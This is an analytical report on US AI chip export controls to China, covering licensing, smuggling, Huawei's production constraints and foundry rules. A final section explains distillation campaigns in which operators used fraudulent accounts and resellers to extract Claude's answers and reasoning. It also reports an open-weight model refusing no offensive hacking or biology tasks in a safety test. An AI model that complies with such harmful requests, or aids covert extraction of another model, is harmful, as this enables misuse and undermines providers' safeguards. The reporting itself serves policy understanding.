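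The slower links on the A800 and H800 connect chips inside the same server. During training, the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip with slow links may sit idle while it waits for data. Good programmers can hide much of the delay by scheduling transfers while the chip works on something else. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this in 2024 when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Working around the slower links took Chinese developers engineering time, but they still had nearly all the computing power of the unrestricted chips. The H100e unit does not account for link speed, so an H800 counts as one H100.

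The H20 was a poor chip for training. A training run that needs 32,000 H100s for three months would need about 214,000 H20s to finish in the same time. The H20 was much better at running finished models, because a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which the H20 could do quickly.

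Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster with a single user. Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, so the H20 can do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens a second and the H100 for about 14,100. Operators use the spare arithmetic capacity by serving many people at once, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. In this example, the H20 is faster up to about 40 simultaneous users. Beyond that, its arithmetic speed limits its output and the H100 is faster. Long conversations favour the H20 more than this calculation suggests, because the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's text.

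Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the restriction of April 2025, with a combined power of about 220,000 H100e. By its figures, that is a little under a fifth of all the compute China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. At 0.15 H100e per chip, it implies about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each, or some $82,000 per H100e. An H100 costs about $30,000, so Chinese companies were clearly buying H20s for something other than their arithmetic speed.

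The figure of 220,000 is therefore misleading for running models, because those H20s had the combined memory bandwidth of nearly 1.8 million H100s. Smuggling gave China three times as much arithmetic capacity as the legally sold H20s did, but less memory bandwidth. The median estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 is about 466,000, and even if every one had been a B200, with twice the H20's bandwidth, their total bandwidth would have been lower.

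### What the January 2026 rule allows

The January 2026 rule limits both processing performance and memory bandwidth, but at much higher levels. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives as another example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so officials may well have set the limits to include it. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. Exporters must report a chip's link speed, but the rule doesn't limit it.

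The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for chips going to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. For example, Alibaba might get a licence to run H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would probably refuse one for the same chips at an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore.

A volume cap also limits the total TPP of a product sent to China to half the total TPP of that product shipped to customers in the United States, counted from its first American sale to the date of the application. The cap is looser than it sounds, because a chip that Americans no longer buy can still have a large allowance. For example, if Americans had bought 2 million H200s by the end of 2025 and none since (invented figures), Nvidia could still send 1 million to China. But the cap does prevent another chip like the H20 from using this route,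 because a chip that nobody in America buys has an allowance of zero.

Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. BIS can check the first promise against an order book, but it can hardly verify the second, which depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made.

The conditions on customers are stricter. The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep military and blacklisted users from accessing the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, its customers may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on a rented H200. BIS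 would struggle to enforce it inside China.

Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application describes. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to cross the Pacific twice. Under a separate measure, the government collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

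### How many chips arrived

For most of 2026, outsiders had to guess how many licences BIS had granted. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Since an H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as slightly more, the approved chips add up to at least 879,000 H100e. That is four times the arithmetic throughput of all the H20s and more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

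Far fewer chips arrived, and by May Reuters had found no deliveries. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong. H200s for customers based in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (AiSeek, 2026), a summary of press reports.

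By then the main obstacle was in Beijing. In August, China began admitting small numbers of H200s under its own import licences, granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company still had to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

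Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One source said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Nvidia's accounts are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips. If the money had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, which is implausibly low. Sales in the previous quarter don't explain the difference either. Even if Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was $100 billion, 1 percent of it would have bought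 only about 33,000 chips. Perhaps most of the chips in Hong Kong are unsold stock that Nvidia has not yet counted as revenue, or the two sources were wrong.

| Stage | Number of chips | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to sell | 3.4 million | Licensing records, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,000 | The same records |
| In storage in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, November 2026 |
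| Nvidia sold | About 80,000 | $2.4 billion of revenue in one quarter, at $30,000 a chip |
| Chinese companies received | About 10,000 each for several companies | One unnamed person, November 2026 |

The last two rows are roughly consistent, since eight companies with 10,000 chips each would account for the whole $2.4 billion. The best estimate for chips in use on the mainland is therefore in the tens of thousands, perhaps a tenth of what BIS approved. Including all 879,000 in P would greatly overstate it.

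Beijing has held back the chips because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It had restricted the H20 in 2025 for the same reason. In July 2026, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritize Chinese chips for running models. The total was likely to be under 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved.

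Chinese companies want far more than that. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. Small numbers of H200s have reached the mainland through middlemen and indirect routes. Some may be legal exports under American law but illegal imports under Chinese law. A chip belongs in P if its user is the one named in the licence, however it crossed the Chinese border, but it counts as a leak if a middleman has sold it to somebody else.

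A weaker chip, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, could add more lawful compute than the H20 and H200 together. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards comply with the export rules and need no licence, so Congress would have none to examine. Cards that are not for data centres are exempt only if their TPP is below 4,800, or 0.3 H100e, so three million of them could provide at most about 910,000 H100e. Slower links would make the cards awkward for training, and the orders may not all be delivered.

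Kress also announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why.

### The company with the empty office

BIS cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200s into servers. New York Times reporters visited its registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found an empty building with wires hanging where the lights should have been (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of the newspaper's account). The building's directory did not list New Matrix and the property managers had no record of it, according to 彭 (2026), *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, a Taiwanese summary.

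The approval and the empty address both seem well established, but what they mean is less certain. New Matrix was only about 17 months old, and young companies often register at an address where nobody works. But it was supposed to assemble servers, which takes a factory, and its website showed no employees, vacancies or history. Chinese company records connect its owners to an investment fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts infer that New Matrix may be a front for businesses linked to that fund, but no government has confirmed this.

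New Matrix is an assembler, and assemblers normally pass servers on to somebody else, so the approval does not show that it would have used the chips itself. Some headlines still describe it as a buyer, including Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, which refers to two companies with empty offices. Nobody has published how many chips New Matrix was due to handle or shown that it received any. The case is evidence that vetting was weak, but it is not evidence that chips were diverted.

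This is quite strong evidence of weak vetting. The January rule requires exporters to describe the final recipient's security, but an assembler may only handle the chips before they reach that recipient. A link to a blacklisted fund would not necessarily have blocked the licence either, since the United States has suspended its 2025 rule on majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted companies. BIS staff may also have had little time to check. Kessler pressed them to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also claims that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" in its licensed sales.

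### The argument over licensed sales

Supporters of licensed sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips build up years of code and habits that do not transfer easily to Huawei's. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted". Sales also bring Nvidia revenue that it can spend on research and that would otherwise go to Chinese rivals.

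The revenue was modest in 2026, since a 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million. The H20's $18 billion mattered more, but Nvidia could earn much of that elsewhere while American customers want more chips than it can make. The claim about rivals is also doubtful if Huawei can already sell every chip it produces.

The more serious argument for the sales is that they would keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese officials seem to believe this, since they have turned away chips that their own companies badly want. But their resistance also makes the strategy hard to carry out, because Beijing can admit just enough H200s to train its best models and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. China then gets the benefit that Washington most wanted to withhold, without the broad dependence that was supposed to justify the sales. American leverage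 is also limited because refusing to sell more chips would not stop the H200s already in China from working.

Opponents point first to the added compute. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so the approved sales would have increased this total by more than 40 percent. The roughly 80,000 chips Nvidia appears to have sold would add only 4 percent. Even so, a company with 10,000 H200s in one place could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months.

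They also object to the customers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they received approval for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, though the figure counts approvals, not shipments. Being on the list does not by itself prohibit exports, so the approvals may have been lawful, but they seem inconsistent with a rule meant to keep the chips from military users. The Commerce Department replied that its rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

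Another objection is that other governments could reasonably question why they should enforce the controls when the United States allows legal sales. Washington wants Malaysia and Thailand to give up money and trade to stop H200s from reaching China, while it licenses the same chip for Tencent and collects a tariff on it. This is an argument about incentives, though, and 2026 is a poor test of it because the United States also imposed stricter rules on Southeast Asia in November.

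Beijing's import policy has made both sides' predictions hard to test, because neither the predicted dependence nor most of the predicted compute has materialised. That could change quickly if the Hong Kong stockpile is as large as Reuters's sources believe. If Beijing admitted 600,000 H200s, they would add about 30 percent to the compute China had at the end of 2025. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not affect chips that have already left the United States, and Hong Kong's government does not enforce American export rules.

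## Counting the chips made in China

Chinese factories' output is D in the leakage share. Published estimates of it differ enormously, mostly because analysts start from different stages of production. China's most advanced chip factories could process enough silicon for millions of AI chips a year, but the supply of memory those chips need may be enough for only a few hundred thousand.

### From a wafer to a finished chip

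A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each copy is called a die. Huawei designs the Ascend line of accelerators and relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to make the dies. The die in the Ascend 910C measures about 665 square millimetres. Dividing the wafer's area by that gives 106, but only about 80 whole dies fit because rectangles leave gaps at the edge of a circle.

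Many of the 80 dies don't work. Large dies are more likely than small ones to contain a defect, and SMIC has to make these with older equipment because it cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its best chips. It prints the finest layers in several passes instead, and each pass can introduce errors. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that the yield (the share of dies that work) had reached about 40 percent for Huawei's AI chips.

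A packaging plant then joins two working dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one 910C. If the package fails, the plant usually loses the good parts inside it as well. The number of finished chips is therefore:

Finished chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8) × share of packages that work

A finished 910C performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.76 H100e. This somewhat overstates its practical performance, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model.

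### The step that limits Huawei

The same report has the most detailed public figures for each step. It puts SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It forecast that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. The example below assumes that Ascend gets a third of SMIC's 2026 capacity and that three quarters of packages work.

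| Step | Calculation | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for Ascend | 20,000 a month × 12 | 240,000 |
| Dies printed | × 80 | 19.2 million |
| Working dies | × 40% | 7.7 million |
| Packages the dies could fill | ÷ 2 | 3.8 million |
| Packages the memory could fill | 2 million stacks ÷ 8 | 250,000 |
| Finished 910Cs | 250,000 × 75% | 188,000 |
| H100e | × 0.76 | About 140,000 |

The memory supply limits output to a fifteenth of what SMIC's dies would allow. If SMIC gave Ascend only 5,000 wafers a month and its yield fell to 20 percent, it would still make enough dies for 480,000 packages, nearly twice as many as the memory could fill. A better yield or another factory at SMIC would therefore do little to increase the number of AI chips China has in the same year, while a second source of memory would increase it far more.

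Patel and colleagues estimate slightly more, 250,000 to 300,000 chips, from the same 2 million stacks. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could yield "millions" of dies a month, which can't be right, because that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies even if every die works. The claim is reasonable for a year's output.

China's requests in trade talks support the view that memory is the bottleneck. In 2025, its negotiators asked the US to relax controls on HBM, but not controls on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

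### How much of the output rests on leaks

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. The 2025 total is equivalent to roughly half a million H100s. Many of the parts came from Taiwan and South Korea, so counting all of these chips as Chinese production would be an overstatement.

The United States has barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence since 2020. Huawei got around this by having other companies place the orders. In 2024, researchers took apart one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied having any business with Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. Most of the Ascends shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, which need one die each, and 653,000 of those for 2025 were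 910Cs, which need two. The two years' shipments needed at most about 2.2 million working dies, so the TSMC dies alone could have covered them, although SMIC also supplied some.

Chinese buyers also accumulated 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung sold 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million between 2 December 2024, when BIS announced controls on HBM, and the end of that month, when companies had to comply. Those sales were lawful. A shorter notice period would have kept far more HBM from Huawei than customs inspections since then could have.

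Smugglers have also kept bringing memory into China. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a method that exploits the way BIS classifies packages. BIS bans exports of HBM on its own to China, but it classifies a package by its processor. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises the method. A smuggler designs a processor too weak to be useful in a data centre, and packaging firms outside China bond Samsung or SK Hynix memory to it. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E, a recent type, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The account relies on anonymous dealers, and it establishes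 a method and a shortage but gives no volumes.

Foreign parts complicate the leakage share. An Ascend built on a die that TSMC was tricked into making is effectively a leak, even though Huawei designed it and a Chinese plant packaged it. In the invented example used earlier, C is 100, P is 20, D is 30 and L is 10, which gives a share of 20 percent. If half of D came from dies obtained through proxies, D would fall to 15 and L would rise to 25. The share would then be 25 ÷ 65, or 38 percent, with no change in the number of chips in China.

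### Leaks of manufacturing equipment

A smuggled chipmaking machine can produce chips for ten years or more, whereas a smuggled accelerator adds a fixed amount of compute. The largest penalty for unlicensed exports of such equipment is the roughly $252 million that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, agreed to pay BIS in February 2026. The company had shipped $126 million of equipment to SMIC through South Korea in 2021 and 2022 without the required licences, and SMIC presumably still has it. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, but less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue.

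Much more equipment arrived legally. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its own equipment rules and relies on their governments to adopt matching ones. Patel and colleagues found that those governments often took six months to do so or never did, and Chinese companies used the delay to order years' worth of machines. They could also buy some scanners from the Dutch company ASML that can make 7-nanometre chips, though slowly and at a higher cost. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

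This equipment explains why SMIC's capacity is no longer the bottleneck. It could also relieve the memory shortage, because CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 in case Washington blacklisted it. CXMT's total capacity was about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, and SemiAnalysis calculated that less than half of China's memory capacity could produce tens of millions of HBM stacks. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert ordinary memory lines to HBM. Controls on those tools are probably more useful than further controls on the machines that print dies.

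### The foundry rule and how BIS tightened it

TSMC had difficulty with proxies because a foundry (a factory that makes other companies' designs) often can't tell what a chip will be used for. Under BIS's 2023 guidance, a design with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign. But a less complex chip could still exceed the performance limits, a customer could lie about the chip's speed, and the contract might forbid the foundry from looking at the design file. The customer could also have another company package the dies into something more powerful.

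The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packagers, from January 2025, to presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a controlled AI chip. The bureau chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count as tests because factories can check them without trusting the customer.

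A foundry could overcome the presumption by showing that BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer, by packaging the chip itself and verifying the transistor count, or by having a packaging company on a BIS list do both. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, above the basic limit of 30 billion reported by 이형두 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, in South Korea's Electronic Times.

The November 2026 rule leaves only the approved or authorised designer route for companies located or headquartered in China, other countries of concern, or the five countries that BIS considers a high diversion risk. Suppose a Chinese-owned designer in Singapore wants TSMC to make a 7-nanometre chip with 25 billion transistors. Before 19 November, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the transistor count and deliver it. TSMC now needs a licence unless BIS has cleared the designer. 이형두 says the rule aims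 to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and dividing an AI processor into chips that each stay under the limit.

After the change, TSMC immediately halted affected customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC will generally offer those customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. BIS's list of approved designers includes no mainland Chinese company. One source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, about six years after Huawei lost lawful access to it.

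So the first version of the rule left a substantial gap, and it may also have lacked enforcement. In August 2026 a member of the House was still urging the government to make chipmakers check their customers properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The new version will hurt designers that relied on TSMC more than it hurts Huawei, which already makes its dies in China. Huawei may still be affected, because Chinese phone companies that lose access to TSMC could compete with it for SMIC's wafers.

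### Output and market share in 2026

SemiAnalysis made its forecast in September 2025, and Huawei has since changed its chips. Its main product for 2026 is the 950PR, which performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.5 H100e. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, cites a research note with a target of about 750,000 chips for the year. It doesn't name the firm behind the note, and brokers have an incentive to be optimistic about companies whose suppliers' shares they sell. If Huawei reaches the target, those chips will provide about 380,000 H100e, equivalent to about 150,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

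That is more than twice the result of the worked example, and Huawei would need a source for the memory. It announced the 950PR with 128 gigabytes, the same as a 910C. At that size, 750,000 chips would need as much memory as 6 million of the 910C's stacks hold, three times what SemiAnalysis expected from CXMT. Huawei sells the 950PR with HBM under its own brand. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that the company has not named its source and that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei may have a better domestic supplier than outsiders know about, it may be using foreign memory, or it may miss the target.

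There is some evidence that Huawei still depends on foreign memory. According to The Information, Huawei has told customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find it themselves. The research note, by contrast, credits Huawei with its own breakthrough in HBM. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, which would take eight of the largest HBM3E stacks. At $4,000 each, the stacks would cost $32,000, close to the price of a complete 950DT. Huawei would be unlikely to ask customers to buy memory at that price if it had plenty of its own.

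A defensible range for Huawei's 2026 production is therefore about 140,000 to 400,000 H100e, and the higher end probably depends on foreign memory. In September, Huawei admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Market shares make Chinese production look much stronger. The most widely quoted ones come from TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, and appear in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

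| Share of China's AI server market | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers, including Nvidia and AMD | 34% | 21% |
| Chinese chip companies, led by Huawei and Cambricon | 46% | 56% |
| Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves | 20% | 23% |

The two Chinese rows add up to 79 percent for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives a higher forecast, which the headline attributes only to "analysts". Both figures count chips supplied by Chinese companies, regardless of where the chips were made. A processor designed in Hangzhou by an internet company and made by TSMC counts as Chinese, but it isn't evidence that China can make AI chips.

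A rising share doesn't have to mean rising production either. If Chinese suppliers' sales had stayed flat while foreign sales roughly halved, the Chinese share would still have risen from 66 to 79 percent. Beijing's own limits on American imports could explain much of such a fall in foreign sales.

Market shares also depend on whether they measure units, compute or revenue. Suppose that Chinese companies buy 80 Huawei 950PRs and 20 Nvidia H200s. Huawei has 80 percent of the units but only 67 percent of the compute, because an H200 is twice as fast. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026) gives 80,000 yuan as the 950PR's price before the latest increases. At that price, Huawei has 60 percent of the revenue if an H200 costs 210,000 yuan (about $30,000), but only 30 percent at the mainland prices of late October, when an eight-chip H200 server cost 6 million yuan. High prices for Chinese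 chips have the opposite effect and raise Huawei's share of revenue. The newer 950DT costs 250,000 yuan, partly because chip companies pay several times the international price for memory, so Huawei's revenue can grow much faster than the compute it delivers.

### Whether the controls created their own substitute

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers and the motive they had lacked. Jensen Huang made this case in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure. The argument is plausible, because a company that can buy an H100 has little reason to rewrite its software for an Ascend, and without customers Huawei would learn more slowly what to fix. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek now works closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. That cooperation would probably have been harder to arrange if DeepSeek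 could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced ambitious targets for domestic production in 2015. Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rule. People often cite this history to argue that China would have made its own chips anyway. It shows that the controls did not create the ambition, but it doesn't rule out that they affected the pace. 2022 is also a poor dividing line for Huawei, because the United States had already put it under export restrictions in 2019.

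Both sides tend to treat "the controls" as one policy, but its parts have opposite effects on Huawei. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, while restrictions on memory and equipment reduce the number Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that if Huawei had enough HBM for all its dies, it could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. The estimate is rough and SemiAnalysis favours strict controls, but it is hard to dispute that more HBM would let Huawei make more chips. While Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, more demand mostly raises its prices and profits. Those profits can pay for more factories, so the critics' argument is much stronger for 2030 than for 2026.

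Investment dates could help to separate the two explanations. A chip factory takes two or three years to plan, build and equip, so companies must have decided before October 2022 to build most of the capacity that opened by 2024. If the controls sped up expansion, companies should have approved more projects after that date than they had already planned. Older kinds of chips, such as those in cars and washing machines, offer a comparison, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in them too but Washington did not restrict most sales. If Chinese suppliers gained market share equally fast in those chips, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

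Purchasing records from 2025 would be even more useful, because Chinese companies could not buy the H20 from April until July, when the US allowed sales again. If private companies rushed to order Ascends in April and cancelled in July, the controls were driving substitution, but the controls mattered less if their orders followed instructions from Beijing. Alibaba and ByteDance have the records, but neither has published them.

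## Checking what AI capability spreads without the chips

China had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, about a tenth as much compute as the rest of the world, but its best AI models score only a few months behind the best American ones. A developer can learn or copy a lot from its rivals without buying accelerators, though it still needs them for much of its other work. The small gap is therefore not proof that the chip controls leak, as some people believe, or that chips no longer matter much, as others do.

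### What a developer can get from others

Developers can learn methods from published research. In its January 2025 Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that the basic designs of AI models and their supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered. Papers usually leave out the training data, the failed experiments and any trick a company wants to keep to itself. American developers can learn from Chinese papers too. In March 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, published a report on a technique that it then used in its K3 model.

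Researchers who change employers know things that papers omit, including which ideas failed. They can't lawfully bring code or data with them, and they need chips to apply what they know. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Nobody has a good way to estimate how many months of progress such moves give the new employer.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets far more, because the expensive training is already done. They can modify the model and run it privately, but they don't get the training data and have to supply the chips. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill the memory of about 20 H200s, which takes three eight-chip servers. Those servers would have cost more than 18 million yuan (about $2.6 million) in mainland China in late October.

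The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so American ones add little to what China has. Open weights have a more important effect within China, where every other company and laboratory, including military ones, can use a model that one company has trained, and the developer can't stop them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI.

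Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, and only while their accounts work. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese users buy access from resellers, through a grey market that the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described in a joint advisory in September 2026. According to the agencies, the Chinese developer MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its own software work. Such customers also use foreign chips, because every answer is computed in a foreign data centre, but this use does not appear in any chip rental contract.

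Stealing a closed model's weights would give the thief the entire model. However, the American accusations of 2026 concern copied answers, and the best-known criminal case, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, was about trade secrets in chips and data-centre software. The lack of a public case of weight theft is only weak reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

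### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model (the teacher), records the answers, and adjusts the weights of its own model (the student) to make those answers more probable. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new exercises for it. The student improves mainly at the kinds of task its developer asked about, and it must already be fairly capable to learn from difficult answers.

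The step-by-step reasoning behind an answer is especially valuable for copying a model, so American developers hide much of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that extracted reasoning can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a rival's model in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) links this practice to export controls by arguing that large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips, but whether it does depends on the kind of distillation.

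In the largest campaign that Anthropic has reported, the operators exchanged 151 million questions and answers with Claude. Suppose that each answer had 2,000 tokens, which makes about 300 billion tokens, and that the student uses 50 billion weights per token. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × 50 billion × 300 billion ≈ 9 × 10^22 operations

That is less than a thousandth of a 10^26-operation training run, and 1,000 H100s could finish the training in under three days. Even if the answers were ten times as long, it would take less than a month. Anthropic's own servers wrote the answers, so plain imitation needs few chips once the student exists. Anthropic's argument is better for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each exercise many times and learns from its successes, because the student's developer has to supply the computing power for every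 attempt. Creating a capable student in the first place takes far more computing power.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026. The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers, and Lawfare gives the figures. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) added more cases, involving seven Chinese laboratories according to a news agency summary carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

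| Campaign | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Disclosed in February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| Disclosed in February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

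The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. All the counts could include traffic that had nothing to do with training. Anthropic found that resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and a programmer at Alibaba who used Claude to fix a bug would look much like a distiller. The counts could also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected.

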